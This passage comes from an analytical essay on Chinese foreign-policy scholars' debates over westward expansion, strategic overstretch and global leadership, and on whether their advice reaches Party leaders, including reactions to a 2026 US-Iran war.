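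India has more reason and more ability to resist. In 2005 an American newspaper revealed a Pentagon-commissioned report that described Chinese port projects along the route to the Middle East as a "string of pearls". China's foreign ministry denied that any such strategy existed. Wang thought the denial was a mistake and wanted China to pursue an Indian Ocean plan openly and confidently. But two of the ports, Gwadar in Pakistan and Hambantota in Sri Lanka, lie on either side of India, and Pakistan is both India's main enemy and China's closest partner. It is hard to see how China could carry out this plan while following Wang's advice to draw closer to India.

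The United States is also still competing in the region. Zhao Huirong, another scholar in Sinocism's digest, describes an American push to obtain Central Asian minerals through supply chains that exclude China. Zhao doubts that this push will displace China but expects it to raise China's costs. In 2012, the lack of this kind of competition was one of the main attractions of turning west.

### Restraint or expansion?

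Wang's reasons are the main evidence for reading him as an advocate of restraint. He began from the danger of war with the United States. Yun Sun expected his plan to require tacit concessions in East Asia, and thought she already saw one in Beijing's support for tighter United Nations sanctions on North Korea. In 2013 Wang wrote that development at home was the harder and more important task. He ended the 2015 essay by saying that China had a right to satisfy its growing appetite but "need be neither gluttonous nor rude". During Joe Biden's presidency, he urged Beijing to make no new enemies and to concentrate on domestic affairs, according to Pekingnology's *Wang Jisi's public advice for China's foreign policy*.

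His recommendations look more like expansion. He wanted China to have a larger role in Eurasia and the world, a say in the Middle East's worst conflicts, supply bases on distant coasts and readiness to use force. *How a seminal paper in 2012 predicted our world today*, Lo's generous assessment ten years later, lists the need for an "alternative expansionary policy in Central Asia" among the themes of Wang's article. Yun Sun compared the idea to Mao's rule for guerrillas: retreat where the enemy advances and pursue where he retreats. She thought it changed the direction of China's rise but not its pursuit of global power.

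Rolland makes the strongest claim. She argues that Chinese strategists have not really been debating, because they agree that a great power must expand and differ only over how far. She treats their denials as concealment. Denials are weak evidence, but if they count as signs of guilt, nothing a scholar could write would count against her reading. Her sources also bias her result, because she looked for people who write about China's "strategic space", many of them soldiers, and such people are likely to want more of it. Even so, her survey includes Jiang Peng, who wanted China to stay a regional power.

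Some military officers also wanted China to go west. General Liu Yazhou called the westward advance China's destiny and in 2004 urged the country to "seize for the center of the world", by which he meant the Middle East. Senior Colonel Dai Xu wanted China to join Russia in backing Syria and Iran to keep the United States partly tied down in the region. Wang had considered and rejected a milder version of Dai's idea, letting the United States get bogged down there on its own. He wanted to work with the Americans in the Middle East on terrorism, nuclear weapons and oil, so he was probably not just looking for a weak point in their position.

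So Wang wanted China to show restraint towards the United States while expanding its relations with nearly everyone else. This makes sense as long as the Americans are leaving the places that China is entering. Once both countries are there, marching west no longer avoids a clash and may only shift it to those places.

### The Iran war of 2026

In 2026 the United States fought a war with Iran, and Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of Asia's imported oil passes. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding. Wang had expected trouble in the region to come mainly from within states rather than from wars between them, and he had counted on the United States leaving. But China and the United States did not fight each other, and a war between them was what he most wanted to prevent.

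Most of the Chinese scholars whose reactions Sinocism summarises drew conclusions about America. Niu Xinchun, now at Ningxia University, wrote that the United States had lost another regional war and had no answer to the blockade. He thought the principle of free navigation, which it had upheld since 1945, had collapsed too. Liu Zhongmin of Shanghai International Studies University saw the end of American hegemony in the Middle East and a crisis of trust between Washington and its Gulf allies. Others were more careful. Zheng Yongnian called the agreement a time-out and said Iran had never had a real prospect of victory. Most experts at CICIR thought the terms favoured Iran, but their colleague Li Yanan pointed out that the two sides had put off the hardest questions, including Iran's nuclear programme and control of the strait, for another 60 days.

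The blockade poses a problem for both sides of the land-sea dispute. Gulf oil travels to China by ship, so a country that turns to the Middle East for its energy still depends on the sea, as the maritime school has always argued. But if Niu is right that the world's strongest navy could not keep one narrow strait open against a much weaker country on its shore, a larger Chinese fleet would not have secured the oil either.

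These scholars said much less about what China itself should take on in the region. Yan Xuetong came closest to seeing an opening. He observed that countries had for years looked to China for trade and to America for security, and that some were now beginning to seek security cooperation with China as well. This fits his long-standing case for alliances, but the summary of his remarks includes no recommendation that China protect anyone. Zhou Bo of Tsinghua suggested that China could provide a more limited service by taking custody of Iran's enriched uranium, as Russia once did. That would give Beijing the voice on the nuclear issue that Wang had asked for in 2013, without obliging it to fight.

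None of the Middle East specialists in the digest proposes that China guarantee a Gulf state's security or send its navy to reopen the strait. In the same digest, Liu Xiaochun, writing about Chinese companies abroad rather than Iran, argues that in special circumstances the state should support them even by military means. Eleven years earlier, Wang had asked China to prepare for that.

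## Why do other scholars urge restraint?

Ports, bases and security promises cost money, and they alarm other countries. Many Chinese scholars therefore argue for restraint, meaning that China should limit its foreign commitments and not try to take over the role of the United States. They give four main reasons:

- China is not strong enough to lead the world.
- Leadership would cost more than it is worth, even if China could afford it.
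- Other countries would combine against a China that pushed too hard.
- No country should dominate the others, and that includes China.

Most of these scholars give more than one reason for restraint. The differences between the reasons still matter, because someone who thinks China is too weak to lead may change their mind once it is stronger (for instance, because it leads in AI), but greater strength should not sway someone who objects to dominance itself.

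### What counts as overstretch?

Pu and Wang, in their 2018 survey *Rethinking China's Rise*, treat strategic overstretch as a matter of costs and benefits, so having many commitments does not by itself mean a country is overstretched. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country spends $10 billion a year on loans, aid and bases that bring it $15 billion in trade and security. Its benefits exceed its costs. If it then adds $10 billion of commitments that bring only $3 billion, it spends $20 billion to get $18 billion and is overstretched, although its first commitments are still worth keeping.

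Real benefits are much harder to measure. A loan for a foreign port may bring repayment, goodwill, a place for warships to refuel, or nothing, and it may take twenty years to find out which. This may be one reason for the disagreement Pu and Wang found. Most Chinese scholars thought policymakers should pay more attention to overstretch, but they disagreed about how overstretched China already was and about the goals, means and time horizon of its strategy. Some saw the West's troubles as a strategic opportunity, while others feared that Beijing had acted too boldly and too soon.

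Inoue (2019), in *Discussions in China Regarding Xi Jinping's Major Power Diplomacy*, compared three of the best-known participants in the debate. Shi Yinhong was the most worried, because he thought China was spending more abroad while its resources shrank. Yan Xuetong thought the active policy had worked and wanted to keep it within China's means. Wang Jisi wrote in 2018 that Chinese publicity presented the new diplomacy as a brilliant success, while officials and researchers in Beijing judged it more soberly. All three opposed excessive expansion. Even Shi usually wrote that the risk of overstretch was growing, rather than that China was already overstretched, so the three differed mainly over how close China was to its limit.

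### Is leadership worth the price?

Shi prefers a banking term, "strategic overdraft". Lam (2017), in *China's Global Power Projection Hit With "Strategic Overdraft"*, reports that Shi, who was also an adviser to China's cabinet, published a warning under that name in late 2016. He was worried about military pressure in the seas near China and about the Belt and Road. Lam adds that the consultancy McKinsey estimated that improving infrastructure across Asia and Africa could cost $2–3 trillion, about twelve times the Marshall Plan, and that China's foreign-exchange reserves had fallen from $4 trillion in 2014 to $3 trillion in early 2017. These figures show the scale of the ambition but do not prove a loss, because McKinsey was estimating the whole job, not China's share of it, and reserves can fall for reasons unrelated to the Belt and Road.

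Shi (2018) explains his reasoning in *中國的戰略探求與轉變中的美國和世界* ("China's strategic search and a changing America and world"), an article for a Hong Kong journal. He divides Xi's early foreign policy into two phases. Until autumn 2014, Beijing relied mainly on "strategic military" means, such as building up its forces and confronting Japan over disputed islands. It then turned to "strategic economics", including the Belt and Road and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. But it also kept up the military effort, so its total commitments grew.

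Meanwhile, Shi wrote, economic growth was slowing, state revenue was shrinking and financial risks were rising. (Revenue was still growing, though more slowly.) The government could not cut its spending on welfare, the environment and economic reform, and it was spending much more on the armed forces and projects abroad, with little assurance of a good economic return. He compared China to a bank customer whose deposits are falling while withdrawals rise sharply.

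Other scholars looked at particular projects. Cheng Yonglin, an economist in Guangzhou, examined the sea routes of the Belt and Road in *海丝谋划、风险评估与监控监管* ("Maritime Silk Road planning, risk assessment and supervision"). Cheng (2017) thought both the costs and the expected returns had become more uncertain, which raised the risk of overstretch. He recommended that China concentrate on a few pivotal countries and continually check what it got for its money.

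Zhang Yunling, who spent most of his career at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said in a 2024 interview, translated in Sinification's *China and the World*, that Beijing passes Belt and Road targets down to the provinces and requires all of them to take part. He said that some know little about the countries they deal with, and that they often pay less attention to costs, benefits and sustainability. If he is right, China could take on too much without its top leaders deciding to do so.

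In July 2018 Xu Zhangrun, a professor at Tsinghua, complained more bluntly in an open letter. Inoue reports that Xu criticised the government for spending heavily on aid to developing countries, and on lavish international conferences held out of vanity, while so many problems at home remained unsolved.

Shi's remedy was to slow down and spend differently. He wanted China to give less one-sided attention to the countries on its west and more to the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, which had technology it needed. This directly opposes marching west, at least in its more expensive forms. In a July 2023 speech, *The Belt and Road Initiative and China's Strategy*, Shi still supported the programme but wanted Beijing to choose its projects much more carefully and respond better to what developing countries needed. He argued that resources at home were tight and that developing countries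 were growing more suspicious of China.

### Would other countries combine against China?

Even a cheap policy can arouse suspicion and make enemies. In his 2018 article, Shi accepted that the military pressure of 2012–2014 had made China stronger. But it had also led the United States to put more effort into its "rebalance" to Asia and helped Japan's government loosen the limits on fighting alongside its allies. China's construction of artificial islands in the South China Sea later encouraged America's partners to build security ties with one another. Shi wrote that in about three and a half years China had opened or hardened many "fronts" and could not expect to win on any of them in the foreseeable future.

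Shi traced part of the trouble to "triumphalism", which he saw among the public and, to a lesser extent, in the government. Before 2012, many in the foreign-policy elite had believed in a Chinese version of the G2, in which good relations with Washington came before everything else. Shi thought relations with China's neighbours deserved equal priority. His objection also applies to current arguments for a G2, because China would still have to deal with its neighbours.

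Shi also described a period when Beijing eased off. From September 2016 it behaved more mildly in the South China Sea and improved relations with the Philippines. In August 2017 it agreed with India to pull troops back from a disputed border area. That October it ended a dispute with South Korea over an American missile-defence system, after about a year and a half of pressure that had achieved nothing directly.

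Shi, who has translated Clausewitz into Chinese, used Clausewitz's idea of the "culminating point of victory" to explain the value of easing off. An attacker gains by advancing up to a certain point, but going further gains nothing more and invites a counter-attack. Shi argued that China had delayed reaching that point by easing off.

Pu and Wang saw a clear correlation between more scholars urging caution and policy becoming more moderate, but they did not claim that the scholars had fundamentally changed policy. Shi's account suggests other causes: the slowing economy, the election of a friendlier president in the Philippines, and Trump's victory, which frightened Beijing.

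By 2024 he was much gloomier. Shi (2024) wrote that relations between China and the United States were more complex and riskier than at any time in the past half-century. In his view, China had worked towards three aims since Xi came to power:

- to influence global governance, and in some chosen areas to lead it alone
- to gain an economic and diplomatic advantage over the United States and other outside powers in the Asia-Pacific and the developing world
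- to gain, sooner or later, a military advantage over the United States in the western Pacific

He thought two rival alliances were already taking shape. Within two weeks of an angry meeting between American and Chinese diplomats in Alaska in March 2021, China and Russia seemed to have formed a quasi-military alliance, and China and North Korea were again calling each other allies. Joe Biden's administration was gathering support from as many developed countries as it could.

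The Chinese abstract of Shi's article is franker about who was driving this than most official writing is. It describes the United States as on the defensive and losing one advantage after another, with the main momentum on the Chinese side. Shi advised "bottom-line thinking", which means preparing for the worst case in order to avoid it. According to his translator's summary, he did not think either government wanted a war, but he expected reopening official communications to have limited effect and called for new safeguards.

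A sceptic could answer that the United States would have tried to contain any China of this size, however politely it behaved. Shi's account partly supports this, since he says Washington began the strategic military competition in Obama's second term and the trade and technology war under Trump. But even if American hostility was unavoidable, China might still have avoided hostility from its neighbours.

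In *戰後八十年東亞國際關係概談* ("An overview of East Asian international relations in the eighty years since the war"), Shi (2025) points out that few countries have as many strong neighbours as China. He expects the United States to keep its overall advantage for a long time and China to become clearly stronger than every other country. This could simplify China's task, because it would have only one stronger country to worry about. Shi argues that China should avoid a large war with the United States unless it has no choice, and stay on good terms with as many neighbours as possible.

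He accepts, however, that China may have to fight limited wars, and he lists winning one or two decisive contests among the things that lasting great powers have done. He also wants great powers to gain important allies, avoid having too many enemies, and avoid confronting those enemies for too long or too often. His ideal is a rise that lasts, and he notes that some countries reached the top and then quickly fell.

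Some scholars blame China's language as well as its actions. Zheng Yongnian, who now argues for a G2, called the government's over-ambitious presentation of the Belt and Road a "fatal error", according to The Diplomat (2018). He thought Beijing had made accusations of seeking global hegemony inevitable by attaching the name to so many regions and projects. In 2023 Shi likewise asked Chinese experts to be careful about discussing the programme's strategic importance in public. Better wording might help a little, but other governments can also judge China by its ports and warships.

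In *大国竞争与新时代的中国经济发展战略* ("Great-power competition and China's economic development strategy in the new era"), the Beijing economists Ju Jiandong and Liu Bin (2024) warn that the established power may deliberately lure China into overstretch. They therefore advise China not to replace American hegemony or rule the world jointly with the United States, and to supply only as many global public goods as it can afford. A Party official told Shambaugh much the same about American intentions more than a decade earlier. Like Shi's concern, this one does not depend on the United States being weak. But while Shi worries that China will provoke its rivals, Ju and Liu worry that it will do what they want by taking on too much.

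### Is China strong enough?

In an article of August 2017, Yan, who wanted China to be more active, warned it against taking on too much. He argued that the achievements of 2012–2014 had proved the new policy right, and that keeping a low profile had worked less well once China became the world's second-largest economy. But he thought China should set its goals issue by issue, according to its relative strength. Because it was further behind the United States in military power than in economic power, it should take on less responsibility for international security than for the world economy. He thought it should never take on more responsibilities overall than the United States had.

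He wrote that acting like a superpower went beyond China's strength and would lead to "strategic precipitance", or rushing ahead too soon. China should concentrate on East Asia, where it was far stronger than its neighbours and the gap was growing. Resources spent in Europe, Africa, the Middle East or Latin America would bring only a "limited harvest". The United States, in his view, had made too many promises in secondary regions and received too little in return.

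Yan wanted a rising power to make some gains, pause to consolidate them, and then go on. Writing in a Party newspaper, he went so far as to remind readers of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt to industrialise China almost overnight, which ended in a catastrophic famine. His argument was about speed. He assumed that a rising power should try to become a dominant one, so his advice would change as China grew stronger. A scholar such as Shi, who worries about how other countries will react, would find that harder to accept, because China's military pressure has alarmed its neighbours most in East Asia.

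Some prominent people outside the universities also thought China was overrating itself. In September 2018, Deng Xiaoping's eldest son, Deng Pufang, told an audience that included the whole Politburo Standing Committee to keep a clear head and plan according to China's real conditions. Inoue reads this as indirect criticism of Xi's diplomacy and a call to return to his father's low-profile foreign policy.

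In an interview that a Shanghai news outlet published on 12 March 2026, a reporter asked Da Wei, who directs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, whether American withdrawals from international organisations had created a vacuum that China should fill. Da answered that China neither seeks nor intends to replace the United States and that nobody should expect it to, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *Da Wei* (2026). He said China was not a hegemonic power, did not want to become "a superpower in the traditional sense", and lacked the strength to fill the gaps in global governance alone. He wanted existing bodies, including the United Nations, to work better, and he accused Western commentators of projecting their own idea of power politics onto China.

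Da thought many countries were right to expect China to play a larger role. He expected it to take on more responsibility and wanted it to speak out more clearly against states that resort too readily to force and endanger other countries' leaders. He named no states, but the United States had recently seized Maduro, and American and Israeli air strikes had killed Iran's top leaders in late February. Taking a clear position requires fairly little of China, and Da did not say what it should do if the offending state ignored it.

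In the same interview, Da rejected the "world minus 1" idea on which Jin Canrong and his colleagues had based their economic proposal. He did not think the other countries were uniting, because China and Europe were also at odds, as were Russia and Europe. He added that China's trade surplus had just become the largest in human history and that surpluses on that scale could not last, so China had to rebalance its economic relations with other countries.

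Da thought stable relations with Washington depended more on China's strength than on goodwill, because the Americans would accept coexistence only if they concluded that they could not gain overwhelming superiority. He therefore urges restraint in what China does for the world but not in building its strength, particularly in its economy and technology.

Da made his second statement at a public seminar at Renmin University on 17 June. He argued that China had neither the will nor the capacity to take over the role the United States was giving up, according to *As the US dismantles its global hegemony, will China step up?* (Yang, 2026). He said China was following a different path based on the equality of sovereign states, and that its influence rested on partnerships, not alliances. He also observed that the United States became the world's largest economy in the late nineteenth century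 but took more than fifty years to assume global leadership.

That comparison is a better argument for patience than for refusal, since the Americans did take over in the end. Da's claim concerns both China's capacity and its will. Its capacity may well grow, and the gap in material capabilities that Yan and Sun cite as the reason for Beijing's modesty could close too. The important question is whether China's will would then stay the same. An outsider cannot settle that from Da's word, because officials say the same thing about China's intentions whatever they believe. His remark about the trade surplus is more useful evidence of independent judgement, since he is asking China to do something that would hurt it.

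### Should any country dominate?

Zhang Yunling's objection to dominance is more convincing than most because he applies it to his own country. In his 2024 interview, he told Tang Shiping that all major powers, including China, tend towards self-centredness and hegemony. He thinks China feels inferior because it is less developed than some other countries, and superior because of its size and long history. He believes scholars have a duty to restrain this self-centredness.

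He gave two examples of trying to do so. When someone suggested that China join the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), he advised that this was impossible and would badly damage relations with the group. When Yunnan province wanted a Chinese-led organisation for the countries along the Mekong river, he warned the foreign ministry that the plan was very risky. ASEAN's members care a great deal about keeping their organisation at the centre of the region, and China would threaten that by joining it or setting up a rival.

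Zhang therefore welcomes a moderate amount of outside constraint. Unlike the United States, which came out of the Second World War with absolute dominance, China is rising in a world where smaller states guard their independence, most countries do not want it to become a hegemon, and maintaining hegemony is enormously expensive. Zhang thinks these pressures help China by keeping its bad tendencies in check, provided that they do not turn into confrontation or an attempt to destroy it. He also doubts that China could revive the old tribute system, which would require it to be powerful enough, protect the other members from danger, and let them gain more from the relationship than it did.

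It is hard to say when constraint becomes confrontation. Tang pointed out that ASEAN countries like to rely on the United States for some of their security and on China for their market, and that many Chinese scholars are uncomfortable with this. Zhang is relaxed about this arrangement because he believes that no country can now invade China, a view that others rejected when he put it in a report. Anyone who still fears attack will see an American base in the Philippines as a threat, not as a constraint that improves China's character. The Oxford scholar Rosemary Foot, who introduced the translation in Sinification, also thinks that Zhang largely neglects the serious tensions in China's current relations.

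Zhang objects to hegemony, not to leadership itself. He said he would support China leading the reform of the international order if it could, as one option among others. He wants China to build and renovate institutions, which he calls "temples", without demolishing any.

Jia Qingguo of Peking University bases his case for shared leadership on where he expects the world to go. In an interview in November 2025, he said that the decline of the West was "decentralising" the international order and that global governance was moving from Western leadership to "multilateral co-governance". If power is spread among many states, there is no dominant position for China to take over. He saw the shift as a chance to reform institutions and give emerging countries more responsibility, provided that they balanced rights with duties. But his institute's online summary of the interview, iGCU's *Global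 Governance is Shifting from "Western Leadership" to "Multilateral Governance"* (2025), also calls China a "key participant and leader" in global governance, so co-governance evidently allows some countries a larger role than others. Jia's forecast that no country will dominate also doesn't explain why none should, so his argument would weaken if power became concentrated again.

### Is American decline an opening?

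Supporters of a bolder policy reply that the United States is giving up its position now and that China should take the opportunity. The American analyst Ryan Hass, in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*, finds Beijing confident that a "lane is opening" to revise the political side of the international order. He reports that most Chinese observers agree America is in relative decline but dispute how fast.

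They also disagree about what is declining. Jia Qingguo sees a loss of economic power, political influence, military strength and cultural appeal. Experts at CICIR, whom Hass quotes, describe a "strategic stalemate", in which the United States has lost some hard and soft power but remains strong overall. At the June seminar, Da Wei said that America's "global institutional hegemony" was ending and unlikely to return, because the world was turning from liberalism towards nationalism and realism. But he did not think American national power was in decline. He thought Washington had switched from leading through institutions to leading through coercion and deals. If so, China may have openings to lead at the United Nations while still facing a very strong American navy.

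Jia Min, a research fellow in Shanghai with a background in American history, is cautious about saying that the United States is in decline. In Pekingnology's *Jia Min* (2026), he says that the popular phrase "the East is rising and the West is declining" fitted a particular period when China was coping better with shocks, and that people have wrongly turned it into a general rule. He divides American history into three stages of about eighty years each and thinks a fourth, driven by AI, began around 2020. He expects the United States to be restless, ambitious and energetic. Three stages are too few to establish a cycle, but his doubts about the slogan do not depend on there being one.

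If America is in deep and lasting decline, China's opening will still be there in ten years, when China may be stronger. If the decline is shallow or will end when Trump leaves office, China has a reason to act quickly, but it would be acting against a country that is still very powerful. The case for haste is stronger if China's own power is about to peak. Hass lists an ageing population, local government debt, weak consumer demand and falling prices among China's problems. When Tang raised the possibility of a peak, Zhang replied that China had not yet reached it.

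Some scholars agree that China has an opening to lead but still advise against a bid for leadership. In *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025), An Gang, a fellow at Da's centre, writes that opportunities in global governance, geopolitics and industry are tilting in China's favour, and that China has signalled its intention to play a leading role in global governance. Yet he thinks China should not treat foreign policy as a contest for global leadership, or accept a G2. He thinks that the faster China's influence grows, the more realistic it needs to be, because its intentions can exceed its abilities and other countries may not see those intentions as it does. He is particularly worried about a "ring of conflicts" forming in China's neighbourhood.

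Hass says that Beijing sees America's long wars in the Middle East and south-west Asia as one cause of American decline, and has concluded that it should avoid taking responsibility for other countries' problems. Anyone who accepts this explanation has a reason to be wary of China taking over America's commitments in those regions.

China's spending has so far been closer to what the cautious scholars advise. Hass finds that state lending for Belt and Road projects has shrunk considerably, foreign aid has stayed roughly flat, and China has not moved to replace the aid America withdrew. He thinks China has probably gained influence in Africa, Central Asia and South-East Asia over the past year, but has lost ground in Latin America. China's treatment of opponents has been less restrained. In a dispute with Japan in 2026, Beijing used military pressure, detained Japanese businesspeople and restricted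 exports of rare earths. In Shi's account, this kind of behaviour drives China's neighbours closer to the United States.

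## Does the scholars' debate influence the Party's decisions?

China's leaders have cut their lending abroad, as many cautious scholars advised, but they have also put pressure on Japan, which would be a mistake by Shi Yinhong's reasoning. Chinese scholars have recommended such a wide range of policies that some of their advice will match what the leaders do even if it has no influence. To show influence, one needs to know how an idea could have reached the leaders and whether they would have acted the same way without it.

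### How an idea can reach the leaders

Scholars' most direct written route to decision-makers is the internal report, or *neican*, an advisory document that only officials read. According to The East is Read's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases*, these reports can bypass the usual levels of the bureaucracy. Universities, think tanks and news organisations submit them. A professor can therefore publish a cautious article and submit a frank report on the same subject, and outsiders will see only the article.

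Some scholars speak to the leaders in person at study sessions held by the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so officials. War on the Rocks lists briefing the Politburo among the ways think tanks can exert influence. But the leaders choose the subject, so an invitation is better evidence of what interests them than of what they will do.

Ministries consult scholars more routinely. They commission studies, and some researchers spend time working in Chinese embassies. One Fudan University institute describes itself as a key partner in the Foreign Ministry's policy research for 2025–2027, on a web page that reposts the Global Times' *Conflicts between US-Israel and Iran risks sliding region into war of attrition* (2026).

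Scholars also sit on advisory bodies. Jia Qingguo is a standing member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, which advises the government but cannot make laws. In March 2026 he called for research institutions and diplomatic departments to share more intelligence internally, according to Sinification's *Trump's Tiger-Riding Predicament* (2026), a monthly digest of Chinese commentary. If even someone in Jia's position sees a need for this, many scholars are probably giving advice without knowing much of what officials know.

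*Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), from the Berlin research institute MERICS, finds that think tanks inside Party and government bodies have the most direct effect on policy but the least freedom in their research. Those with no public affiliation have the least effect and may struggle to get data. The East Asian Institute's *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking* (2025) describes foreign-policy think tanks as having "guided autonomy", meaning that they supply background information and specific recommendations while the Party keeps control of diplomacy.

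The rarest way for a scholar to influence the Party's decisions is to become one of its leaders, as Wang Huning did. He was an academic at Fudan when he visited the United States in 1988, and in 1991 he published *America Against America*, a book about the country and its problems. Zhou recounts in *China's Strategic Turn and Its Logic* (2025) that Wang moved into central government in the 1990s and has served Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi Jinping. Wang joined the Politburo Standing Committee in 2017 and became chairman of the CPPCC in 2023.

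Wang's career shows that a professor can reach the top of the Party, but it is harder to tell what he changed once he got there. In *A Revanchist Chinese Foreign Policy* (2025), Friso Stevens of the University of Helsinki mentions Xi's "wisdom and statesmanship" and puts Wang's name in brackets after Xi's, as if Wang were the real author. He may be, but leaders do not credit their speechwriters. Wang has also served three leaders whose foreign policies differed considerably, which suggests that he is skilled partly at finding a theory to suit each of them. To gain his influence, he had to leave the public debate.

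### What would count as influence?

A relatively clear example of expert influence on policy is China's description of itself as a "near-Arctic state", although it is nearly a thousand miles from the Arctic. Sabine Mokry, a Hamburg researcher who wrote a book about Chinese experts and the national interest, discusses the example in the CSIS podcast episode *How Experts Shape Chinese Foreign Policy* (2026). According to a summary of the episode on StationLM, the phrase came from a polar research institute in 2010, eight years before the government adopted it.

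The phrase is so odd that officials probably took it from the experts rather than inventing it separately. That doesn't show that the experts changed what the government wanted. Officials may have already decided that China needed a say in the Arctic and then picked the most useful description available. There is less evidence of scholars' influence in the debate over global leadership.

### The call for a more active policy

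The scholars who wanted China to drop its low profile seemed to get their way in October 2013, when Xi urged diplomats to strive for achievement. If he was following their advice, he was following a minority of scholars. The Lanzhou meeting of 2010 had endorsed the low profile, and only about a fifth of the articles on core interests called for abandoning it.

The best-known academic case for the new policy, "striving for achievement", came after the policy itself. Stevens credits Yan Xuetong with expounding the policy and cites his 2014 article. For Deng's advice to keep a low profile, Stevens cites a 2011 article by Wang Jisi, published about twenty years after Deng gave the advice. Yan had been calling for a more active China since at least 2011, so he was not simply following Xi, but both articles explain policies that already existed.

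Steve Tsang, who directs the China Institute at SOAS in London, and Olivia Cheung of King's College London offer two other explanations in *CLM Insights Interview with Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung*, an interview about their 2026 book. The first is that the 2008 financial crisis exposed weaknesses in the American-led system and made Hu's government more confident, even assertive. The second is that Xi supplied a vision of what China should do next, whereas Hu had nothing to replace Deng's approach.

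Both steps could have happened without the scholars. The crisis could have led some scholars and some leaders to change their minds independently, which would explain why they did so at about the same time. Scholars may have made the new policy easier to defend, but there is little evidence that they caused it beyond the fact that their arguments came first.

### Marching west and the Belt and Road

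Wang Jisi's proposal to march west is more likely to have influenced the Party, because it was more specific and came closer in time to a policy decision. His article appeared in October 2012. In September 2013 Xi proposed an economic belt along the old Silk Road, and a month later he added a maritime route. The two became the Belt and Road Initiative. Lo says that Wang's article set out the programme's economic and strategic rationale, and describes Wang as one of the most influential advisers to the foreign-policy establishment.

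That makes it plausible that the article reached the people who planned the Belt and Road. But they could have got the idea elsewhere. Shao Yongling and Shi Yinhong had suggested a new Silk Road in 2000, and the government had been trying to develop its own western provinces for more than a decade. Chinese construction and steel companies also had spare capacity and wanted work abroad. Xi's plan included a sea route almost from the start, which Wang's 2012 article does little to explain. Influence is a reasonable guess, but settling the matter would take evidence such as a draft, an internal report or a participant's memoir.

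Think tanks became more visible after Xi announced the Belt and Road programme. In *Chinese Foreign Policy Think Tanks' Policy Influence*, Xin (2019) examines how the China Institute of International Studies and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies influenced Belt and Road policymaking, and observes that such institutions' contributions became more prominent as that policymaking intensified. This makes sense, because Xi had announced a very broad idea and somebody had to work out what it meant in practice. Scholars have more room to influence a policy at that stage than when a leader is deciding whether to adopt it.

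### The overstretch warnings

Pu and Wang saw policy become more moderate as the warnings multiplied, but did not claim that one caused the other. The political scientist Minxin Pei points to a different cause in *China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, arguing that the 2018 trade war convinced the leaders that the United States had become an adversary and that they needed a new strategy.

Pei looks for phrases that appear in Xi's speeches for the first time. Xi first mentioned "decoupling" from the United States in June 2019 and a "new cold war" in January 2021, and then used the second phrase 22 times in five years. The Party's five-year outline of October 2015 described a fairly benign world and put economic development first, but the outline of October 2020 put security first. The trade war fits these dates better than the scholars' warnings, which had begun by 2016, though this does not rule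 out some influence from the warnings. Pei's evidence also concerns the whole change in strategy, and avoiding overstretch is only one part of that change.

An office under the Party's Central Propaganda Department commissioned *Lessons from the Cold War*, a volume of fifteen essays edited by the historian Shen Zhihua and published in September 2019. Pei thinks the office probably ordered it in 2018. Liberal scholars in China have long blamed the Soviet collapse partly on imperial overreach and an unwinnable arms race. Pei suspects there is now wider agreement that Moscow was unwise to contest American power all around the world.

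So the leaders may well have received a historical version of the overstretch argument, and they had asked for the history themselves. It is unclear what they concluded from it, as Pei says. Xi's speeches blame the Soviet collapse chiefly on a loss of belief, and in 2018 he complained that nobody in the Soviet party had been man enough to resist.

The leaders did not follow all of Shi's advice. Shi warned against antagonising neighbours as well as spending too much. Pei finds that China's posture since 2020 has been mostly defensive, except towards Taiwan, the Philippines since 2023 and Japan since Takaichi Sanae became prime minister. The leaders seem to have cut spending on distant projects without becoming more patient in disputes close to home. A government short of money would behave in much the same way even without Shi's advice.

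### What scholars cannot publish

These tests depend on what scholars published, and scholars cannot publish everything they think. MERICS finds that Xi's government wants think tanks to be more influential while it narrows what they may say, and that even private ones work under political supervision. Tsang (2025), in *Where Is China Heading under Xi Jinping?*, traces one limit to a 2013 Party document that forbade "historical nihilism", meaning any version of history the Party has not approved. Xi has since declared that China never invaded anyone in 5,000 years. A scholar who thinks the old *tianxia* order rested on conquest would therefore take a risk by saying so plainly.

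Censors also remove articles that do not criticise the Party. In March 2026 they suppressed an article in which the Intellisia Institute, a private think tank in Guangzhou, argued that a long war in the Middle East could become a major strategic opportunity for China. *Regime Survival and International Implications* (Ghiselli, 2026) describes China's first reactions to the war as restrained, framed in terms of international law, and in favour of dialogue. Censors most likely suppressed the article because it would have been embarrassing for a Chinese institute to explain at the same time how China could gain from the fighting.

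But other people made similar arguments. The China-Global South Project reported that Ren Hanjun, a visiting professor at a Peking University think tank, had claimed on the social network WeChat that Trump's gamble would hand Beijing a strategic victory whether America won or lost. Di Dongsheng of Renmin University promised in a WeChat post to explain why high energy prices were good for China, but didn't include the explanation. He gave it in full a few days later, on 30 March, on Weibo, another social network, where he compared China to the United States when it profited from the early years of the First World War.

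Sinification could not tell whether Di had been unable or unwilling to make his case the first time. The official tone had hardened by late March, so he may have judged that making it had become safer, or he may have wanted to finish the argument elsewhere. Self-censorship is usually even harder to detect than this, because writers don't say what they have left out.

The Intellisia case suggests that censorship can make Chinese opinion look milder than it is. The conference surveys of 2014–2017 also suggest this, since opinion there was bolder than in the journals. But censorship can also make opinion look bolder than it is. Tsinghua suspended Xu Zhangrun in 2019, the year after his open letter complained about lavish spending abroad, and other critics of Xi's diplomacy will have noticed. So an outsider can't correct for censorship by assuming that scholars are always bolder, or always more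 cautious, in private.

The intended reader also makes a difference. Writing for an American audience in August, Zhao Long of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies said in *Beyond winning and losing* (2026) that China did not see the Iran war primarily as a contest over influence, and was more concerned about threats to its economy and strategic environment. Di's Weibo post for Chinese readers was all about gains. The two may sincerely disagree, so the contrast proves little by itself. *How China sees the Iran War*, a broader look at commentary in China, finds that the commentary also dwelt on lessons for China's future strategy as competition among the great powers intensifies.

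MERICS warns that Chinese think tanks often carry Beijing's messages to foreigners, including in meetings that mix officials with private experts. In March, Wu Xinbo, a Fudan scholar close to the government, suggested in an American outlet that China could retaliate against US interests in third countries. This may have been a personal forecast, a warning that officials wanted Washington to hear, or both.

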